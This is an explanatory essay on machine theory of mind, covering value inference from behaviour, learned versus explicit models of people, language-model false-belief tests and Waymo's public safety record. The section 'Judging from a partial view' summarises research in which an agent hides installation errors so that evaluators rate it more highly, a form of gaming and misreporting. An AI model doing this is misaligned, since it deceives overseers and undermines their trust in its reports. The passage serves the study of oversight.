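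Suppose an action brings one reward now and another a step later. Add 900 to the first and subtract 1,000 from the second. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel out, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. She will behave the same way under either reward function, so her behaviour cannot show which is hers. With a discount factor of 0.89, the same changes make the action worth 10 more, which may be enough to reverse the choice. Scaling up both changes can make this difference as large as one likes, so a machine with a slightly wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to infer a reward function close to the true one. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about what each action leads to, or what the person thinks it leads to.

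An error in β, the rationality coefficient, is harmless by this standard because it only rescales the inferred values. Skalse and Abate assume, however, that the machine observes the person's whole policy and can adjust the values freely. The error mattered for the pedestrian at the kerb because the car had seen only a step or two and had fixed the scale of the values in advance.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee for every possible reward function, including ones with huge gains and losses that almost cancel out, and they accept that excluding such functions might restore some robustness. Hong and colleagues show that a machine's inferences can worsen only gradually as its model of people becomes less accurate, when it already knows nearly everything about the reward and has one number left to learn. A car estimating its owner's preferred gap is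 close to that situation, but a machine trying to learn everything she values is not.

### Judging from a partial view

Just as a driver can have a false belief about her car's stopping distance, people who evaluate a machine's work can have false beliefs about what the machine did. This matters because developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and further training teaches the system to score well on that function. The standard version of this method assumes that the evaluators saw everything relevant.

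Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an AI does. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and an evaluator sees only the log. The agent can run the installation normally or set it to hide any error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 6 to the evaluator, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and doing nothing 0. If the installation works half the time, running it normally is worth 0.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.

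But an empty log could also mean that the agent never tried. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she rates it at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, and training will favour it. An evaluator who puts the chance at 90% rates an empty log at −5.4, and running the installation normally looks better again.

Lang and colleagues call the agent's behaviour in the first case deceptive inflation, because it gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to look good. For example, it might print a long log that nobody wants to read, because the evaluator would otherwise doubt that it had installed anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and training selects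 behaviour that looks best to her but isn't the best, that behaviour must show at least one of the two faults.

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues explore giving the machine a model of the evaluator's beliefs. In four simulated cases where the standard method failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The remedy can still fail because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had set it to hide errors. From the evaluator's ratings, the machine can therefore learn only the average value she places on the two settings, and even if it knew her beliefs perfectly, it could still conclude that she liked hidden errors. Lang and colleagues prove that in cases without this kind of ambiguity, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors about her values.

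*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier case with real evaluators. Developers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the machine's model of these people includes their belief that the hand was holding the ball, the machine can credit their approval to grasping. By the same reasoning, a car would interpret the gap its owner leaves based on the stopping distance she believes she has.

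Nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré show that a looser model of her beliefs can be enough. The model must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, but it doesn't have to use her concepts. They suggest building such models from large AI models trained on broad data, but have not tested the idea. Their mathematics also relies on an assumption about how her mind works, which is that she rates by adding up the value of each feature she believes is present.

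### Acting on an uncertain model

One way to reduce the danger is to keep several models of a person and reweight them as evidence comes in, as Hu and colleagues do when predicting other drivers. Reweighting cannot separate the explanations of the one-second gap, because they always predict equally well and so their weights never change. But keeping them all can still improve the car's decision. Suppose the car gives a 90% probability to her liking small gaps and 10% to her having misjudged the distance. In the first case, a two-second gap would do her 1 unit of harm by irritating her. In the second, a one-second gap would do 20 units by putting her in danger. The expected harm is 0.9 for the two-second gap and 2 for the one-second gap, so the car should leave two seconds.

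A machine can also lower its confidence when no model fits. If a driver keeps doing things that are improbable under every model, the car can reduce β, draw weaker conclusions from her behaviour and leave more room. This helps with errors that show up as bad predictions. It would not detect the one-second gap, or the error in the network that predicted Shah and colleagues' simulated people so well but inferred incorrectly what they wanted.

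Asking people is more promising, if the machine asks the right question. A driver who likes small gaps and one who misjudges her stopping distance will both say they are happy with a one-second gap. Asking how far the car would travel before it stopped would expose the mistake. Answers are behaviour too, so the machine has to assume that people mostly tell the truth and know their own minds. The second assumption is doubtful, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed what people said about their values. For evaluators, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements made from a partial view with a few made from a full view, which are harder to get. They would also like evaluators to question the AI about what it did, but getting reliable answers was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

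Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated the effects of inertia on moving objects, which makes it more plausible that a driver would underestimate her stopping distance. Other evidence about her values also helps. In de Font-Reaulx's account, values explain one another, so a driver who pays extra for better brakes probably cares about stopping in time. Both inferences assume that she is trying to get what she wants, which few people would dispute.

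People disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Psychologists can measure how far drivers misjudge their stopping distances. But if a driver knows the true distance and still keeps a one-second gap, no measurement of her driving will show whether she is being reckless or just cares less about the risk than other people do.

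## Explicit models of minds and predictors learned from data

Most of the planners and assistants described so far rely on a model of people that an engineer built in, and every such model is partly wrong. An engineer can instead train a black-box predictor on recordings of what people do. Such a predictor doesn't begin with a theory of people, so it can't begin with a false one, but it has to learn from data what a roughly correct theory would have provided from the start.

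### A merge in simulation

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) measured this trade-off in a simulated merge. A robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with a human driver behind it in the same lane or the left one. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. Its reward is highest when it merges in front of the driver, who will slow down for it, and it loses time if it lets her pass first.

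The driver was simulated too. She maximised a reward function covering progress, smooth driving, staying in lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars, and she knew what the robot planned to do. Three kinds of robot had to cope with her:

- The theory-of-mind robot assumed that she maximised a reward function of this form, estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, and used nested planning.
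- The black-box robot used a neural network that took in both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan, and output what she would do next.
- The model-free robot had no model of her and learned by trial and error which actions earned reward.

The theory-of-mind robot and the robot with a black-box predictor both began with recordings of the driver alone on the road. These were enough for the theory-of-mind robot to merge in front of her, because its model included her dislike of collisions and so predicted that she would brake, although the recordings contained no examples of her braking. They also contained no examples of her reacting to anything, so the black-box predictor forecast much the same path for her whatever the robot did, and that robot waited.

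Recordings of her reacting to a car that drove past at constant speed did not help the predictor, because they contained only mild reactions. In the earlier example, a driver brakes half a unit for each unit by which a car intrudes into her lane. If the recorded intrusions are all below 0.1, her braking never exceeds 0.05, and a network can fit those recordings while predicting almost anything for an intrusion of 1. A robot that is given the form of her reward function only has to estimate the weights, and can then predict braking of 0.5.

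Letting the black-box robot collect its own data did not help either. It predicted that she would not make room, so it never tried to merge in front of her and never collected data showing that she would. The predictor caught up only when the researchers gave it recordings of a robot that already drove as well as possible around this driver, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data and still earned less reward. Part of its disadvantage was unrelated to predicting people, since the other two robots had a model of how cars move and could plan ahead.

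The comparison so far favoured theory of mind because the driver behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind robot assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore altered the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one stopped in panic when a car came up close behind, and one wanted to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot still did better at first. With near-ideal data, the predictor matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

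Some of this was luck, because the theory-of-mind robot cut in after wrongly predicting that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down for it. Cutting in was a poor choice over the short stretch the robot planned for but a good one over the whole drive, so the false prediction made up for the short-sighted planning. Swamy and colleagues point this out, and they expect a predictor with enough of the right data to perform better in general. They had also abandoned an earlier task, in which the robot approached a driver from behind to make her move over, because almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan.

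The theory-of-mind robot also coped better when the researchers trained both robots with the original driver and tested them with the altered ones. But several of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging in front of them easier. The study is good evidence that built-in assumptions can replace data when data are scarce and the robot has to influence someone strongly. It covers only one manoeuvre and no real people, and its predictor was a small network even by 2019 standards.

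### What enough data can teach

A person's goals and beliefs affect other road users only through her actions. If a woman steps into the road because a van hides an approaching car, a recording of the scene contains the van, the car and her step. A network that predicts such recordings well enough must capture the regularities produced by her belief that the road is clear, even if nothing in the network is labeled a belief. It can also capture what models of noisy rationality leave out, such as habit, panic and misjudged speeds. It keeps improving with more data, whereas more data does not add terms to a reward function that has a fixed set of them.

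Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested how much this approach can achieve at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their network resembles a language model, with small movements in place of words. From five seconds of traffic, it predicts the next eleven for eight road users at once, and each one's next movement depends on what all of them have done so far. The network therefore makes a conditional forecast of how people will react to the car, although nobody gave them a reward function. As computing power grew, its forecasting errors fell predictably, and so did its mistakes when it drove in a simulator where its own actions affected what happened next.

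Recordings on this scale contain the merges missing from the training data for Swamy and colleagues' predictor, because human drivers often merge in front of one another. But they include only merges that drivers chose to make. Suppose the other driver made room in 98 of 100 recorded merges. In 60 of the 100, the other driver had begun to slow before the merge started, and all 60 made room. Of the 40 who hadn't begun to slow, 38 made room, or 95%. In the earlier example, a robot should merge at 98% and wait at 95%, so using the overall rate would lead it to merge in front of a driver who hadn't begun to slow, when it should wait. A good network will account for the other driver's speed, but the merging driver may also have relied on a signal that the recording left out, such as a nod.

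Rare events are another difficulty. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same computing budget, the best language model is about fifty times larger than the best driving model. They suggest that driving models instead need more examples to cover the less common kinds of driving.

A low error rate also does not show what a network has learned about other people. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had learned to drive by imitation or by trial and error. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a network's internal activity, where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. The networks did encode these predictions, most reliably for vehicles going straight. With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at picking out the one that mattered for safety. In near-collisions,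 the prediction came too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, its planned path became safer, so the network was using these predictions to plan.

When Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles from the scene, which should make driving easier, the networks drove worse. This is evidence against any deep understanding of traffic, since the networks had apparently learned to rely on other cars as a cue. Most of these networks learned from no more than about 90,000 nine-second scenes, or 225 hours, roughly a two-thousandth of Waymo's data, so larger systems may not have this problem.

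Systems that go straight from camera images to driving have improved quickly on interactive scenes. Bench2Drive, a simulated test that *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes, has 220 routes through 44 kinds of situation, including merging, overtaking and giving way. An older system, TCP, successfully completed 15% of the routes and 10% of those that required giving way. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of 72%. It also warns that the scenarios are brief and that the systems had trained in the same simulated town, so the results reveal little about how they would drive in unfamiliar places.

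Vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, have done worse with gestures. According to *SafeGesture* (2026), Bossen and colleagues found that such models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 out of 1 at classifying pedestrians' traffic gestures, while an expert scored 0.70. They tested no frontier model, so the best current systems may do better. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) also describes such models as too unreliable for cases like a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Part of the problem is that recordings of pedestrians' gestures remain scarce, according to *Gesture Matters* (2026). The observations in Leeds, Athens and Munich showed that ordinary crossings rarely depend on a wave, but getting through a blocked junction may depend entirely on one.

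### A network that learned about false beliefs

A predictor can learn to allow for false beliefs without a built-in model of belief. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the actions of artificial agents in a small grid from observations of their behaviour. One part of the network summarises an agent's past behaviour, a second summarises the current episode, and a third combines the two into a prediction. This design separates an agent's lasting character from its passing states, but the researchers did not build in the assumption that agents have desires or beliefs.

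ToMnet learned to infer an agent's goals from very little evidence. If an agent had once gone out of its way to reach a particular object, the network predicted that the agent would seek the same object in a new maze. This prediction was less confident when the agent had simply taken the nearest object.

The researchers then staged a version of the story about Sally. An agent saw the object it wanted, then had to walk away to an intermediate target before coming back. While it was away, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, whereas ToMnet's input covered the whole grid. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would return to the object's old location. A version of the network trained without any swaps made the same kind of prediction.

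A rule that distant changes have little effect on an agent's next step would not fully explain ToMnet's predictions. When agents could see different distances, the network inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour and adjusted its predictions accordingly. But the boundary it learned between what agents could and could not see was blurred, and it sometimes predicted that agents would respond to changes out of their sight. Rabinowitz and colleagues also had to train it on the agents' own reports of where they thought things were before it could state an agent's beliefs, and pedestrians do not supply such reports.

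### Tests of language models

Language models learn to predict text, and their developers do not build in beliefs either. They now pass many false-belief tests, and researchers disagree about what this means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. Michal Kosinski used forty newly written tasks, so that no model could have memorised the answers, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to familiar tasks. In one, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would now believe it contained popcorn.

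Those models are now old, but the question of robustness remains. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced stories with a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one player is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "flour", "anchor", "biscuit" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "biscuit" is the natural choice, because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's job, the sailor has no reason to think of baking, so both should pick "anchor". If neither knows, both should pick "house", which has nothing to do with either job.

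Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases. In the third, it did poorly unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other thirteen models, all smaller, scored only 20–30% in the second case, often because the player with more information failed to account for the other having less. Gemini's result is impressive, but the same model had written the word lists, which may have made the intended answers easier for it to identify. It was also coordinating with a copy of itself, whereas a car has to coordinate with people.

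In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how two mid-sized models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, arrive at their answers to such a task. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The questions are where Alice would go and where the photograph shows the truck. A third version uses a few lines of code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes.

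The researchers recorded the output of one small component while the model read one story, inserted that output while the model read another, and measured how much the answer changed. One group of components detected whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. A later group then retrieved the old or the new location. Mostly the same components performed these steps in all three versions. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed the models' answers about Alice slightly more than a signal taken from other stories about beliefs did.

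This resembles Heyes's submentalizing, in which a general process produces what looks like mind-reading. People seem to rely on something more specific, at least in part, since one region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs, and their stories were simple. GPT-4o got only 9% right on a test they cite that used stories chosen to be difficult, though adults also fail some altered tasks. A general process for spotting outdated information could still track beliefs if the model applied it to the right person. Their stories do not test whether the model can do this, because only one person's belief is ever in question.

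An autonomous vehicle also has to infer a pedestrian's beliefs from her movement, because no narrator says what she saw. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) tests language models on this difficulty. The model must decide whether to go or yield at a junction, and it can learn the other driver's disposition only from how that driver's car moves.

### Explicit models in robots

An explicit model may contain very little. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes small robots, each of which carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before acting, a robot simulates each of its possible next actions, predicts what will happen to itself and to others, and rules out the unsafe actions.

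In one experiment, a robot travelled down a corridor among five other robots that stood in for people. It updated its simulation every half second, and none of the others came within its safety distance. According to Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind*, it took 50% longer than when it went straight ahead without predicting anything. When two such robots met head-on, they usually passed without trouble, but in one of five trials each predicted that the other would keep going straight, so both turned the same way and had to sidestep again, as people do on a pavement.

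The simulator in these trials attributes hardly anything to the other robots beyond moving in a straight line unless something is in the way. A later experiment came closer to attributing a goal. A robot watched another take a detour, then simulated whether a direct route had been available. If it had, the watching robot inferred that the detour was intended and copied it. If an obstacle had blocked the direct route, it copied only the destination. Winfield says the design falls far short of a full theory of mind. Its advantage over a trained network is that the robot can explain an action by reporting what it simulated.

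More recent work puts an explicit step inside a learned system. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose a destination and a driving style from a passenger's words, mood and circumstances. One version made these choices directly, while the other first wrote down the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, preferences and tolerance of risk. On 240 real cases, the explicit step raised accuracy from 79% to 81% for the destination and from 81% to 85% for the driving style, or about five and ten more correct cases respectively. The system could evidently learn most of what it needed without the step, though an engineer can inspect the written version when the car gets something wrong.

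Modelling minds is not always worth the effort, either. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) cites simulations in which very simple machines with a fixed set of states come to cooperate and fight without any model of one another. A US military research programme built AI coaches with some theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams, but the teams' tasks needed so little social reasoning that the ability was largely redundant. Gurney argues that there is nothing to reason about unless the parties have different information. By that argument, a vehicle would rely on forecasts that take little computation most of the time and reason about beliefs when a van blocks someone's view.

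### When a predictor has a theory of mind

Knowing whether an engineer wrote a machine's model or a network learned it is not enough to tell whether the machine has a theory of mind. Swamy and colleagues' robot had an explicit reward function for the driver but no way to represent a false belief. In *StylePredict*, Chandra, Bera and Manocha (2020) use the term "theory of mind" for a formula that labels drivers aggressive or conservative from how they move among other cars. The formula does not attribute goals or beliefs to the drivers.

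A better criterion is how the machine's predictions are organised. A learned predictor has a theory of mind if it represents what a person wants or believes separately from the facts, and if changing that representation changes its predictions as the person's actions would change. Representing goals and beliefs separately from each other also lets a machine predict combinations it has never seen. With four possible goals and four possible beliefs, a machine that has only memorised what usually happens needs examples of all sixteen combinations. This criterion is testable, and a predictor can meet it to a greater or lesser degree.

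A false-belief test for a driving system would use pairs of scenes in which the pedestrian, the car and their movements are identical, but in one scene a van has blocked the pedestrian's view. The system's forecasts for the two scenes should differ, even when the van is in a position new to the system. ToMnet passes a version of this test on a grid, and language models pass it in simple stories. Swamy and colleagues' explicit model would fail because it assumes that the driver sees everything. Waymo's study does not report such a test. Its network received each road user's position, direction, speed and size, so it might learn what a van hides, but it received no direct information about whether a pedestrian was looking at her phone.

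The explicit model handled new situations better than the predictor did in the merge, with the reservations already given. ToMnet handled unfamiliar mazes and agents, but predicted less well when the agents were of a different kind from those it was trained on. The driving networks that got worse on emptier roads handled new situations badly, as did GPT-3.5 in the transparent bag test. The best result for a learned system in a new situation is Gemini's performance in an unfamiliar word game.

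Researchers have studied changed goals the least. Suppose a driver who goes straight at the same junction every morning moves into the turning lane to collect a sick child from school. A machine that represents her goal should revise it at once and expect her to head for the school at the next junction too. ToMnet can distinguish agents with different goals, but in its experiments each agent kept the same goal throughout. It also weights all of an agent's past episodes equally when it adds them up, so it would probably be slow to detect a change. The driver who wanted to stay in front of the robot gave the explicit model a test of this kind. The model mispredicted her behavior and benefited by accident.

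Researchers could also look directly for a representation of whether a pedestrian has seen the car, with the methods that Jeon and colleagues used to find predicted positions inside a driving network. If changing that representation changed the forecast in the right way, there would be a good case that the network attributes a belief to her, even though nobody designed it to.

For most of the people it passes, a car needs only a good forecast of what they will do. A machine that serves someone must also distinguish what she wants from what she does by mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot do this from recordings of her behaviour alone, however many it has. The case for building in assumptions about minds is therefore stronger for learning values than for driving, where a predictor with enough data may not need them.

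## What driverless cars on public roads show

Driverless taxis have driven far enough to test the second premise, that a machine will act badly among people if it ignores their goals and reactions. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

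### Crash rates

Waymo publishes its own crash record. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average local drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% lower, but the reduction varied with the type of crash:

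| Crashes causing any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The Waymo figures come from crashes that the company must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Because 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, Waymo adjusts for this in the human figure for crashes causing any injury, but not in the figure for serious injuries. The method has passed peer review and the data are public.

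However, the comparison is with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If a careful, sober driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's overall rate would still be about 64% lower than that driver's, but its rate of front-to-rear crashes would be slightly higher. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its table does not show which vehicle was in front. If human drivers mostly ran into the Waymo cars, as in the earlier analysis of Californian crashes, then front-to-rear crashes, the weakest part of Waymo's record, have to do with how well other people can predict its cars.

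These figures are strong evidence against the claim that a car needs a human-like understanding of minds to drive safely on city streets. If misreading people often led to serious crashes, the effect should have appeared at junctions and among pedestrians, where Waymo does best. But the figures do not show that a car can safely ignore what people intend, because Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend to do. Fast reactions and sensors that cover every direction may also prevent a misjudgement from becoming a crash, and crash figures do not count bad behaviour that causes no collision.

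### Stopping, waiting and going

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for bad behaviour of this kind in 18 hours of YouTube videos, 70 in all, filmed by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. As a driverless car slowed, the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

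The car had evidently detected the family, and it broke no rule by stopping, but it failed to interpret the wave and did not allow for the effect of its own stop. Ignoring that effect is the more serious failure, because the observers in Leeds, Athens and Munich found that people rarely gesture in traffic, whereas any car that waits beside a pedestrian gives her a reason to think she can go. A planner with a fixed forecast of her path cannot represent how the car's stop might change it.

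The videos show that such failures happened, but not how often, because enthusiasts choose what to upload. The systems in the videos date from 2023 or earlier.

Brown's group has since studied timing. *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Stockholm University's early 2026 account of the work, reports that the driverless cars Brown filmed in the United States wait a long time at four-way stops before going. Sometimes they then start at the same moment as another car and have to stop again.

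Suppose a human driver gives a driverless car two seconds to move before concluding that it is waiting for her. If the car decides within one second, it goes first safely, but if it takes two, both set off together. Going first may have been the right decision when the car began to calculate, but the driver has since taken the delay as a sign that the car is waiting. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A bus that stops because it is uncertain still affects everyone around it.

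Waymo's crash record is good evidence that driverless cars can now get through junctions safely. It is harder to establish whether they hesitate less than they did in 2023, because Brown's group analyses individual encounters in depth instead of counting them. Driverless cars now respond to some gestures, though imperfectly. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. One possible explanation is that the software recognised the gesture but did not assume that the officer still wanted the car to wait after the gesture ended.

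### Following rules without negotiating

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many Waymo cars blocked streets, and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. William Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle research initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that the cars drive by "the rules of the road that we give them".

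Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where whoever arrives first goes first. When there are long queues on every side, this rule does little to settle who goes next, and human drivers work out the order by edging forward, waving and taking turns. A car that is programmed with the rule but cannot negotiate may keep waiting because nobody leaves it a gap.

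Delays in remote support also contributed to the blockage. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that the power cut produced so many requests that answers came late. Drivers behind a stopped car cannot tell whether it is waiting for an answer or stopped because of overly cautious driving. The blocked streets are therefore only weak evidence that the cars could not negotiate with other drivers.

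A clearer failure to model other road users involved school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then passed it too early. Waymo had designed its software to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way. Police issued 12 citations, but nobody was hurt.

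These cars had detected the bus and begun to obey the rule. They went wrong because they misjudged what the bus driver was trying to do and were rewarded for being considerate. Waymo responded by making staying still for the bus take priority over getting out of its way, so a car should now wait even if it misjudges what the driver wants.

That remedy may not have been enough. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another Waymo car passing a bus in Austin in January 2026, two months after the update. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* cites the regulator as saying that most of the reported incidents happened after the update.

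Other recalls involved failures of perception and priorities more than failures to understand people. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

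The problem on freeways continued, and California banned Waymo from them on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police who were deliberately holding back traffic. Rivers reports that the car trying to pass the police briefly drove onto the shoulder. A driver who wondered why the police were going so slowly would have stayed behind them, but a rule against overtaking a police roadblock would also have kept the car back. The published accounts do not show whether the car misread the officers' purpose or failed to recognise them as police.

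### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Tempe crash, released a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl had minor injuries.

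Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that Waymo's claim was difficult to verify because the company had not released a video.

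Even if the claim is true, it compares how the two drivers would have reacted once the girl appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly. For a given braking force, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car braking equally hard over the same distance could have stopped from √253, or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, the limit on the stretch it had just left, the car would probably have stopped just short of the girl if she had come into view at the same distance.

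The same calculation shows that anticipation can make up for much slower reactions. Waymo's hypothetical human reacts later, so braking reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93. From 10 mph, this driver would have hit her at less than 3 mph, and perhaps not at all, since a slower approach leaves more room to brake.

NHTSA is examining the car's approach as well as its braking. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account, based on video, places her in a queue of vehicles at a stop sign. Either way, vehicles hid her from view.

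Some points favor the car. Local police said the girl crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Riggs pointed out that many human drivers exceed the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt her more. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause, and NHTSA's investigation was still open in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

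If Waymo's account is right, the car's perception worked. The car was below the posted limit, and it could not have misread the girl's intentions before it saw her. Any failure was in not anticipating a child it could not see. Its speed alone does not show whether it anticipated one, because it might have been going 17 mph out of caution near the school or because it was still accelerating after a turn.

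### A model of a careful driver

Waymo's estimate of 14 mph appears to come from a model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It mainly predicts when such a driver would react to a threat. In June 2026 Waymo introduced a more complete model, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo uses it as a benchmark for how well its cars avoid crashes.

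The underlying research appears in Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which living things act to keep surprise low. Surprise here means a mismatch between what a creature observes and what it expects and prefers to observe. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and not crash. The model works as follows:

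1. It judges where another vehicle is from the size and looming of its image, and it cannot detect very slow looming.
2. It imagines many paths that the vehicle might take, favouring those that follow traffic norms. If the vehicle breaks a norm, for example by crossing the centre line, the model stops assuming that it will behave.
3. It measures how badly its current plan fits these possible futures and adds up this surprise from moment to moment.
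4. When the total passes a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the best. Until then it keeps to the old one.

The third and fourth steps explain why people react faster to more obvious threats. Suppose the threshold is 10. If an oncoming car drifts gently towards the centre line and adds 1 unit of surprise every tenth of a second, the simulated driver makes a new plan after one second. If the car swerves and adds 5 units each time, the driver makes a new plan after 0.2 seconds. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 seconds.

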